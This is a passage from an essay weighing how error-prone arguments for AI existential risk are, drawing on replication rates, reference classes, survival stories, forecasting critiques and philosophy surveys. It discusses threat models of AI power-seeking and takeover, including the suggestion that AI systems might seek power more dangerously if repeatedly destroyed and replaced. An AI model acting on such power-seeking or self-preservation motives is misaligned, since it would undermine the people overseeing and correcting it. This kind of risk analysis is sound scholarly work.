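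### Which arguments people hear

An argument can also become well known because it is exciting. Garfinkel pointed out that AI is more fun to talk about than most causes and gives a surprising, contrarian answer to the question of what matters most. He thought it had also become part of the movement's culture. Sempere, too, worries about which arguments people discover and pass on. If people repeat the most striking arguments, the ones in circulation may be worse than a typical argument on the subject.

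Noosphere89 (2025), in the LessWrong forum post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes Philip Trammell's account of how selection can affect the audience too. People hear an opening argument for an unusual claim, and those who find it weak lose interest. Those who find it convincing go on to the next part, where more drop out. Eventually almost everyone who knows the argument in depth believes it.

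The effect is strong even when each step seems plausible. If 1,000 people hear a six-step argument and 80% of those who reach each step accept it, only 262 accept the conclusion. Those 262 can truthfully say that everyone who followed the whole argument was persuaded, even though 738 of the original 1,000 were not. They can also truthfully say that most people who considered any given objection rejected it.

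This would happen whether the conclusion was true or false. It gives outsiders a reason to discount agreement among people who know the arguments well, but doesn't make the arguments themselves worse. One commenter thought it might, because if a weak early step drives sceptics away, the later steps get less criticism and their mistakes are more likely to survive. Another commenter, Raemon, had taken critics' replies as evidence for the arguments, because over about four years the replies seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence, but thought the selection effect was so hard to remove that people could learn only a limited amount from arguments.

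Neither the calculation with 1,000 people nor Trammell's account includes data on who dropped out of the AI debate. The data on selection come from science, where a preference for positive findings helps explain why effects shrank in the SCORE replications. AI risk arguments therefore share the problem of selection for striking claims with published papers, and no measurement shows that it affects the arguments more.

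Sceptical arguments go through a similar filter. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the criticism of AI risk appears in the popular media, where memorable lines spread further than careful ones. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If he meant that the danger is too distant to matter, Garfinkel didn't find that argument compelling, because nobody can be confident about when advanced AI will arrive. People who leave the debate early may also spend their time with others who did the same, and never hear a reply to their objections.

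### A small group of judges

Garfinkel estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on the technical safety or governance of AI with its very long-term effects in mind. Most of the published case for catastrophic accidents came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Sceptical AI researchers rarely wrote detailed replies, and other doubters might keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. Garfinkel was later interviewed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had promoted the arguments. According to its summary, the arguments had motivated millions of dollars of spending and many career changes, and Garfinkel thought they had received too little scrutiny given that influence.

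He suggested watching for what he called justification drift, in which a community stays as interested in AI as before while its reasons keep changing. He had noticed it in himself, first worrying mainly about catastrophic accidents and later giving more weight to AI destabilising relations between countries. Some technical researchers had likewise stopped relying on the idea that a single system would suddenly become vastly more capable, but remained worried about accidents. Such drift could mean that people are looking for reasons to keep a belief they already hold, or that they dropped a weak argument after finding a better one, as scientists are supposed to do.

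It is hard to say how much a small community raises the error rate. A close-knit group is more likely to share a blind spot, and Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. They expected this as much from protesters looking for danger as from advocates looking for safety. But larger, better-established communities also miss errors, as physicists did for years with the flaw in the collider argument. Garfinkel's description is also out of date. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the case premise by premise and listed the holes she saw in it, which is the kind of written criticism Garfinkel had said was missing.

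None of these people says how often AI risk arguments fail. Garfinkel called the published arguments "not decisive" but still favoured work on AI, partly because no other way of improving the long-run future had a decisive argument behind it. Sempere lowered his own probability somewhat, and Noosphere89 put no figure on the selection effect. The 10% per step that produces 47% is an illustration, and nobody has estimated it from past arguments, so readers who want an error allowance based on this view would have to choose the number themselves.

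## The view that AI risk arguments fail less often than published science

Hardly anyone seems to defend this view outright. The closest thing to a defense may be the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they present catastrophe as predictable and claim very high confidence in it. But someone can be very sure of one conclusion without believing that arguments of that kind rarely fail. Any case for a lower error rate is therefore a reconstruction, based partly on points people have made for other purposes.

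### Errors that come from data

About half of the social science papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate, and a field can reach a rate like that without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies are small, so they detect only 50 of the true effects. They accept a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so about 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also pass. If journals publish only positive results, 45 of the 95 published findings, or 47%, are false. If researchers also try several analyses and report the one that worked, 10% of the false hypotheses might pass, and 64% of published findings would be false.

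Carlsmith did not draw a sample to arrive at his six premises, so his argument cannot fail because of an unlucky sample. Someone who thinks that most failed replications come from small samples, luck and selective reporting might conclude that a conceptual argument avoids most of the risk of error. Defenders of AI risk arguments do not seem to have made this point, but it is the obvious reason to expect a lower error rate.

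The SCORE robustness checks suggest that a good deal of error would remain. The analysts had the original data and differed only in their choice of method, yet about a quarter of their reanalyses did not reach the original conclusion.

People who make conceptual arguments also have choices, starting with which cases to use. One of the ten arguments that AI Impacts lists compares AI to a second species. It holds that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI systems with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. But elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and do not obviously dominate them, and powerful countries mostly haven't wiped out weaker ones. An author who starts from humans and other animals will get a more alarming answer than one who starts from elephants and beetles, and neither has to say in advance which comparisons they will consider.

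Definitions leave just as much room for choice. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, do not count a future as an existential catastrophe if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control would include that future and get a higher probability of catastrophe from the same beliefs about AI. Cappelen and colleagues are open about this and invite readers to substitute their own terms. An author who tried several definitions and kept the most convenient one would be doing something similar to selective reporting, and a replication with new data could not expose it.

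Nobody has measured whether these freedoms cause more or fewer errors than small samples do. Having no data removes one source of error, but this doesn't show that there are fewer errors overall.

### Steps that anyone can inspect

A reader of a scientific paper usually has to trust that the researchers collected and handled their data properly. But an argument like Carlsmith's has its premises and reasoning on the page, and anyone who doubts a step can examine it without a laboratory. A defender of this view could argue that mistakes in such arguments should therefore be found sooner, and that arguments that have survived years of reading are probably better than average.

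This view applies only to arguments set out step by step. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not cleanly lay out their premises and rely on parables and analogies. Mechanize is an AI company with a commercial interest in the answer, but people who study the risk have made similar complaints. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk typically express uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios, without explicit probabilities that a reader could check.

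Even a clearly stated step can mislead. Cappelen and colleagues cite instrumental convergence as one reason to expect conflict with AI systems. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that they have not shown why such conflict would be destructive. The usual thesis is only that power is useful for a wide range of goals, which leaves open how strongly a system would seek power or what it would give up to get it. In Svarc's example, a father needs some power to look after his children, but more power is not always better for him. The argument would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best option is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. Someone who accepts the weak claim can easily come to accept the strong one, since both sound like "AI systems will want power".

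In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues said they were sympathetic to the general point. They added that AI systems might seek power more dangerously if people constantly destroyed and replaced them. They also said their argument only needed instrumental convergence to lower the chance of success by a few percentage points. That is a reasonable defence of a modest conclusion, but they give the premise much less weight than a casual reader might have.

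Readers also have to open the cited sources to check some steps. Cappelen and colleagues criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, and cited a DeepMind spreadsheet of almost 100 alignment failures. Svarc reported that half of the examples in the spreadsheet were older than the method and that many did not involve reinforcement learning. A reader would not learn this from the sentence that cites the spreadsheet.

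Svarc found these problems by reading, as the defence would predict. But reading is less reliable at catching mistakes that readers share. Suppose 20 people examine an argument, and each has an independent 20% chance of spotting a flaw. The chance that they all miss it is only about 1%. If the flaw lies in an intuition that all 20 share, they will probably all miss it, and adding another 20 people like them won't help much. The flaw in the 1999 collider argument went unnoticed for years.

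### A low bar for warnings

Showing that a catastrophe deserves attention doesn't require proving that it is likely. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed after a cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had foreseen the danger, and the day before the launch they concluded that launching would be too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who contributed to the official inquiry, surveyed NASA engineers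 and found they put the chance at about one in 100.

For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard than NASA's. He assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. By that standard, anyone who dismisses AI risk must be extremely sure. Price criticised a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing such concerns as "fearmongering" without the expertise to justify that much certainty.

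Price does not discuss the error rate of arguments, but his point could support a lower one. An argument only has to be reliable enough for its conclusion, and a weak conclusion can hold despite more mistakes. Carlsmith's 5% could be 500,000 times too high and the risk would still be at Price's limit. So an argument that is too unreliable to establish the 5% figure might still be reliable enough to show that the risk is not negligible.

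That works if Carlsmith's probabilities are merely too high, but not if the theory behind them is wrong. If capable planning systems have no general tendency to seek power, his argument gives no reason to believe any particular figure, and the case for concern must rest on other arguments.

Price's principle is also about how much error to tolerate. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept "a very high rate of false positives" to try to catch every heart attack. Doctors are right to examine those patients even though most may be fine, and it could likewise be right to act on warnings about AI even if most of the arguments behind them were unsound. A low bar for taking arguments seriously makes a high error rate more tolerable, but if the bar affects the rate at all, it probably raises it by letting weaker arguments through.

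The *Challenger* is also a favourable example, because people remember the engineers who were right and rarely write about launches that went well after someone had raised a worry. Price acknowledges that those engineers had designed the system they warned about, whereas the link between AI scientists and a future technology is much less direct.

He also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost everything, since anyone can claim that some action carries a tiny risk of an enormous disaster. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". But those probabilities come from the arguments and judgements whose reliability is in doubt. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says there is little empirical evidence and that experts often use their best guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such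 figures as a basis for decisions. AI Impacts reports that the median estimate in groups of relevant experts is often between 0.4% and 5%, and adds that, as far as it knows, none of them has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

### Several arguments for one conclusion

Refuting one AI risk argument does not refute the others. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance of being unsound, which is much higher than the failure rate in SCORE's replications. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are unsound is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one is sound. Together, the five arguments would be more reliable than a typical social science paper.

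The result depends heavily on the arguments failing independently. In the table, each argument still has an 80% chance of being unsound, but part of that chance comes from a single mistake that would make all five unsound.

| Chance of a mistake that ruins all five | Chance that each fails for its own reasons, if there is no such mistake | Chance that all five are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 33% |
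| 20% | 75% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |

With a 50% chance of a shared mistake, the five together do slightly worse than the typical paper. These percentages are invented, but there is good reason to think that real AI risk arguments share a lot. AI Impacts says in a footnote to its list that the ten arguments are often "not pointing to independent scenarios or using independent evidence". Some of them use different concepts to describe the same route to the same catastrophe. The argument about competent agents with the wrong goals, the second species argument and the argument that people will hand most decisions to superior AI systems all assume that AI will greatly surpass human abilities.

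The arguments also share supporters. AI Impacts names people who have discussed each argument favourably, and Carlsmith and the researcher Richard Ngo each appear under three of the ten. This overlap does not make the arguments wrong, but if someone wrongly accepted one of them because of the intuition that greater ability brings control, they would probably make the same mistake about another.

Some of the ten arguments have less in common. One is that AI could speed up the development of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. This argument could hold even if AI systems never pursue goals of their own, so a critic of the power-seeking argument would have to answer it separately. Five arguments chosen for their differences would give more protection against error than five versions of the same worry, though all five would still assume that AI becomes very powerful.

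### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

Cappelen and colleagues start with a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four main ways this could be false. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity could ban the research. Powerful systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

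Cappelen and colleagues call these survival stories, and want sceptics to say which one they rely on. All four face difficulties. AI has attracted a great deal of talent and money, which makes a scientific plateau less likely. A ban would require rival countries to cooperate while racing each other. AI systems may compete with people for resources. Monitoring would have to work almost perfectly for the thousands of years they consider.

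Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A person who gives every story a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) that humanity is destroyed. With a 90% chance for each story, the risk falls to one in 10,000, and with 10% for each, it rises to about 66%. They regard 90% throughout as unjustified and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. They add that even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful would need to be 75% confident that at least one of the remaining two stories succeeds to get the risk down to 5%.

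This is a good way to expose assumptions that sceptics have not defended. The case for destruction could still be mistaken even if a sceptic has no convincing account of survival. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who replied to the paper, thinks neither side is entitled to treat its own view as the default.

Redundancy also helps the sceptic here, since humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true. A commenter on Richard Hanania's blog defended similar reasoning by saying that arguments against AI catastrophe are largely independent, so all of them would have to be wrong. But these arguments can also fail together. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent", then acknowledge that the challenges to good goals and to monitoring overlap, because a system in conflict with people would be harder to control. Their formula can account for this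 overlap if people estimate the chance of successful monitoring on the assumption that everything else has already failed. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should estimate a higher risk than first appears.

Dung thinks the method is more likely to overestimate the risk, because it leaves out any survival story that nobody has considered, such as a world with many powerful AI systems that stop one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth story. If it also had a 50% chance of success, the 6.25% estimate would fall to about 3.1%, below their 5% threshold. They don't claim that their division into stories is the only correct one, so whether the estimate exceeds the threshold depends partly on how many stories someone chooses to list.

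Arguments that describe a particular route to catastrophe have the opposite weakness, because they leave out other routes. Dung therefore treats their results as lower bounds and the survival-story results as upper bounds. If the lower bound came out higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong. Conceptual work rarely allows such a check, although this one can only catch mistakes large enough to make the two estimates cross.

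Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might not come. But people know from long experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has lived alongside extremely powerful AI, so Cappelen and colleagues' list of survival stories is more likely to have a serious gap.

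## The view that no error rate carries over

Calling AI risk arguments more or less error-prone than published science assumes that the two can be compared. Some people doubt this because they think the arguments are so unlike other work that no error rate from elsewhere applies to them.

### One case, many classes

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Suppose that 2% of the drivers in a town crash each year, and 8% of all 20-year-old drivers do. A 20-year-old driver in the town belongs to both groups. The insurer could look only at the town's 20-year-old drivers, but there may be just a dozen, too few to give a reliable crash rate. Matching on type of car and eyesight as well would make the group more similar but even smaller, until it contained only this driver, who has no record yet.

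Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the probability of an event can depend on how we classify it. The accident data give a frequency for every class, but they don't determine which class to use.

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem only for those who define a probability as a frequency, and often as a fatal one. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it. These include subjectivism, which takes a probability to be a person's degree of belief and so seems not to require a reference class. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller had suggested that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied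 that someone would still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief, and that this leads back to the reference class problem. Calling an error allowance a personal judgement likewise doesn't settle whether to base it on retracted papers or failed forecasts.

### Five classes for one argument

Carlsmith's 2021 report could go into at least five reference classes. One is peer-reviewed papers, since the report is a piece of research. Journals retract roughly one paper in a thousand, while about half of the social science papers in SCORE failed to replicate. Choosing this class therefore leaves the allowance for error almost completely open until someone also decides what counts as failure.

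The report's reasoning looks more like that of a philosophy paper, since it defines terms and draws inferences from them. Retractions rarely settle questions in philosophy, so the obvious evidence about philosophers' reliability is how often they disagree. That evidence would suggest a high error rate for contested conclusions.

Carlsmith also predicts what people will build by 2070, which makes the report a technology forecast. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a major invention transforms society at between about 1% and 18%, depending on how he listed the inventions. If someone had forecast a transformation for every invention on those lists, at least four in five of the forecasts would have been wrong.

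Warnings of disaster have an even worse record. Yudkowsky reports in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that taw, a user of the LessWrong forum, grouped the belief that AI will suddenly transform the world with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put their historical success rate at 0%. But a warning can be sound even if the disaster never happens. If ten unrelated warnings each correctly gave a 5% chance of disaster, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten disasters occurred. Any record of past warnings of human extinction will also show only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

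Carlsmith's report is also a risk assessment, like NASA's estimate for the space shuttle or the 1999 paper on the Brookhaven collider. Ord and colleagues describe several risk assessments that went wrong, but nobody has counted how many went right. Some of the famous mistakes understated the risk. NASA's managers, for example, aimed for a risk a thousand times lower than its engineers' estimate. Someone who judged Carlsmith's report by these past assessments might conclude that his 5% was too low.

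So the same report could get an error allowance of under 1% or nearly 100%, depending on the reference class. Averaging the classes would not help much, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one. A useful class should resemble the argument in the features that make arguments fail, so there is good reason to ignore retractions for fabricated data and to separate religious prophecies from warnings by engineers who understood their own rockets. This shortens the list, but more than one class remains.

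### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability, and that none of them works for AI catastrophe.

The forecaster could reason from past cases, as insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, which is accurate enough for their business. Geopolitical forecasts are harder. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, they could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which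 are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a reliable model. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some forecasters assume that advanced AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the physics of asteroids. The assumption also doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

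Finally, a forecaster could point to a good track record instead of offering an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to unprecedented events. They also show that a track record can hide enormous errors about small risks. For example, two forecasters could judge events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true chance, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their track records would look nearly the same, even though the second would give 1% to a one in a million risk.

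Only one event in a hundred has a true chance below 1%, so the two forecasts are identical for the other 99. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasters, depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The average gap between the two scores is only about 0.01 on the events where the forecasts differ, and about 0.0001 over all events. Luck moves a score by about 0.3 on a typical event. This noise averages out with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show who was better. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

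Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can be used to estimate its own P(not A) or P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues used the record of other arguments to address this problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any forecaster who allows for the model being wrong is guessing.

Their case is about the probability of a catastrophe, and it is weaker when applied to the error rate of arguments. There has never been an AI catastrophe, but people have made many arguments about the future, and some of those have already turned out right or wrong. The obstacle about small risks also matters less, because the allowance for error in an AI risk argument is probably not tiny. Among twenty such arguments, someone who thinks 20% are unsound would expect to find four bad ones, and someone who thinks 50% are unsound would expect ten, so checking twenty thoroughly would do much to settle their disagreement.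 But the two people may never agree on which arguments are unsound.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of AI risk are likely to be too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that produce the estimates. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set those aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable position on what governments may do, but it doesn't show that the arguments err more often in one direction than the other.

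### The outside view

Experiments support the advice to start from past cases. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* says that the inside view predicts from the details of a problem, while the outside view predicts from how similar situations turned out. It traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better from their own record than from their plans.

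Yudkowsky accepts this result but objects to extending it to AI. He compares the students' essays to balls drawn from one barrel. Each new essay resembles the old ones about as much as the old ones resemble one another, so the record is a good guide. Advanced AI would not come from the same barrel as anything in the record. He thought some people were nonetheless using "outside view" to end discussion, by naming a reference class and then treating any argument about the details as a sign of overconfidence.

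Yudkowsky also complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other with a class of its own. Taw chose failed prophecies. The economist Robin Hanson chose the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth became much faster after each, and he extrapolated to an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest a change far larger than people expect. Whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it resembled their favourite examples. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions.

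Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to stop the debate and had kept discussing AI long after the post Yudkowsky criticised. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't try to stop debate. Hanson thought inside and outside views differed only in degree, since inside views use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested checking how well others had reasoned with the concepts Yudkowsky favoured, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

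By Yudkowsky's standard, taking an error allowance from journal retractions is a loose analogy, because AI risk arguments differ from biomedical papers far more than those papers differ from one another. But refusing all comparisons would leave only causal reasoning about AI, and an error allowance is meant to measure how reliable that reasoning is. Hanson's suggestion to compare AI risk arguments with others that could fail for the same reasons is more useful.

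In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He thought it had come to cover not only using a reference class but also extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for one's own biases and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The good reputation that reference classes had earned in experiments had then spread to these other methods. Kokotajlo had no objection to reference classes, but he wanted people to name the method they were using. Under his proposal, somebody who halved Carlsmith's 5% would have to explain whether the discount came from replication rates, which other people could check, or from a feeling that the story was far-fetched.

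### Collecting reference classes anyway

Freitas-Groff agreed that superhuman artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities beyond those of people, is unprecedented in an important sense, but he still collected reference classes for it as a starting point. The table shows his figures for human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
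|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction, given that none has caused it | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0% | 0.10% | 0.072% |
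| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

He combined these in different ways and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The ordinary average across the classes is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives small numbers more influence, is about 0.03%. The choice between two standard ways of averaging changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

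The extinction rate for the species class depends heavily on which species are counted as highly intelligent. About half of the species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if the class contains only humans. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is about 6%. Across about 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. Carlsmith made the related point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

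Inventions raise the same difficulty. None has caused human extinction, but it would be rash to conclude from an observed frequency of zero that the next one carries no risk. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction that adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record, so the estimate after *n* harmless inventions is 0.5/(*n* + 1). A list of 81 inventions gives about 0.6%, which matches his lowest figure. Sorting them into seven broad categories would give about 6%, close to his highest.

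Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and not the final word. He thought the complaint about reference class tennis was informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, and laying them out shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Anyone who starts from the effect of humans on other animals should worry more. He concluded that there was a case for concern that didn't rest on speculation, though most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%, and he thought the total existential risk should lie somewhere between this range and the one for extinction.

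These figures can't serve as error allowances because they estimate how likely extinction is before anyone considers a detailed argument. That makes them candidates for P(X|not A), the probability that remains if the argument fails. They fall on both sides of Carlsmith's 5%, so it isn't clear whether doubt about his argument should raise or lower the estimate. They also aren't fully independent of the disputed arguments. The species class is a version of the second species argument on AI Impacts' list, so anyone who rejects that comparison would have to drop the class as well.

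*Precedents for the Unprecedented* instead pairs thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with cases from history. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that past events can offer this kind of qualitative insight. But an author who looks for cases that match a danger will find some, and calculating a rate would also require the cases in which a similar danger came to nothing.

### What someone who names no rate is claiming

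People who say that no error rate carries over might mean that no such rate exists, that nobody knows it, or that nobody knows it precisely enough to base policy on.

The view that there is no such rate is hard to defend. Once people agree on a kind of argument and a standard of soundness, some share of those arguments is unsound, whether or not anyone has counted. The reference class problem is that a particular argument belongs to many kinds with different rates. The same is true of the 20-year-old driver, and Hájek argues that every use of probability faces a version of the problem. If it ruled out error allowances for AI risk arguments, it would rule out car insurance too. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go this far. They say that the uniqueness of AI catastrophe is a matter of degree, that they have no objection in principle to giving unique events a probability, and that better evidence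 could in theory change their minds.

The claim that nobody knows the error rate of AI risk arguments is much easier to defend. Retraction and replication rates measure other kinds of failure, and Freitas-Groff's classes count catastrophes and defects, not unsound arguments. In theory, people could estimate the rate by collecting old AI risk arguments and judging whether each was sound.

How precise a rate needs to be depends on the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly concerned with governments, which must justify restrictions to the people who would lose by them, such as companies that benefit from openly released AI models. A range of 20% to 80% for P(not A) might be far too wide to justify a ban but narrow enough to justify paying researchers to examine the arguments more closely.

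A person who declines to name an error rate can still rely on one. Carlsmith's argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Suppose someone would put it at 0.1% without the argument and at 2% after reading it. If *q* is the probability they give to the argument being unsound, then 5% × (1 − *q*) + 0.1% × *q* = 2%, so *q* is about 61%. A reader who repeats the 5% unchanged is making no allowance for error, unless they would have believed something like 5% anyway. Someone who ignores the argument is treating it as almost certainly unsound, or as no more alarming than what they already believed.

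Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments can avoid the problem by choosing policies compatible with a range of risk estimates and worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. A commenter asked whether the policies shouldn't also be worthwhile if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against restricting AI development, partly because they say it would probably increase the risk. That prediction needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise. Their other reason, that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, applies only to governments. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, who would still have to decide how far to trust the arguments behind those forecasts.

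## How much philosophers disagree and what that implies about their reliability

Philosophy is the closest thing to a large body of peer-reviewed conceptual argument, so its record matters to all three views. If trained philosophers often reach false conclusions despite peer review, unreviewed arguments about AI probably do no better. A good record would support a lower error rate, and a record that nobody can interpret would support the view that no rate carries over. Most of the evidence about philosophers' reliability is about how much they disagree.

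### The PhilPapers surveys

In November 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers sent a questionnaire to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, and 931 returned it. It had 30 questions with two to four answers each. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it or reply in some other way, such as by saying the question was too unclear.

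For the follow-up, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 (23%) replied. Everyone got 40 main questions and at least ten chosen at random from 60 others. To measure change since 2009, they used only the 648 respondents who worked in 100 departments similar to those in the first survey.

The table compares those two groups on six questions. "Rival answers" is the total for the other answers on the list. The remaining respondents skipped the question, combined several answers or gave one of their own.

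| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 | Rival answers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside the mind that people can know about? | Yes | 81.6% | 83.2% | 8.3% |
| Does God exist? | No | 72.8% | 74.2% | 12.5% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine everything they do (compatibilism) | 59.1% | 62.8% | 22.8% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 56.5% | 57.4% | 25.8% |
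| Newcomb's problem: should you take one box or two, when a reliable predictor has already filled them according to what it expects you to do? | Two | 31.4% | 31.2% | 20.1% |
| What makes actions right? | Duties or rules (deontology) | 25.9% | 22.5% | 39.5% |

David Chalmers points out in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that only one view in the 2009 survey, the belief in a knowable external world, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60%.

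Little had changed by 2020. No answer that was already in the lead gained more than 3.7 points. At that pace, compatibilism would reach 80% support around 2070. In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton looked at the philosophers who answered both surveys, and among them the largest gain for a leading answer was 2.1 points. Support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, but its rivals gained less than two points, and the new questionnaire made it easier to endorse several answers at once.

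The most popular answer to two questions changed between 2009 and 2020. In 2009 more philosophers thought aesthetic value was objective than subjective, and in 2020 slightly more thought it was subjective. The other question was whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves. If the rival answers to each question can't both be true, the most popular answer to each was wrong in at least one of the two years.

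The low response rate could have distorted these figures. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the 2020 answers to match the mix of specialisms and genders among those invited, which moved few results by more than three points. They couldn't correct for differences they had no data on, such as whether people with firm opinions were more likely to reply.

### The least error a split allows

A split in opinion shows that some people are wrong, but not which ones. If the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one is true, so the share of people who are right can't be larger than the share who hold the most popular answer. If philosophers split 60 to 40, at least 40% of them are wrong, and if the minority is right, 60% are.

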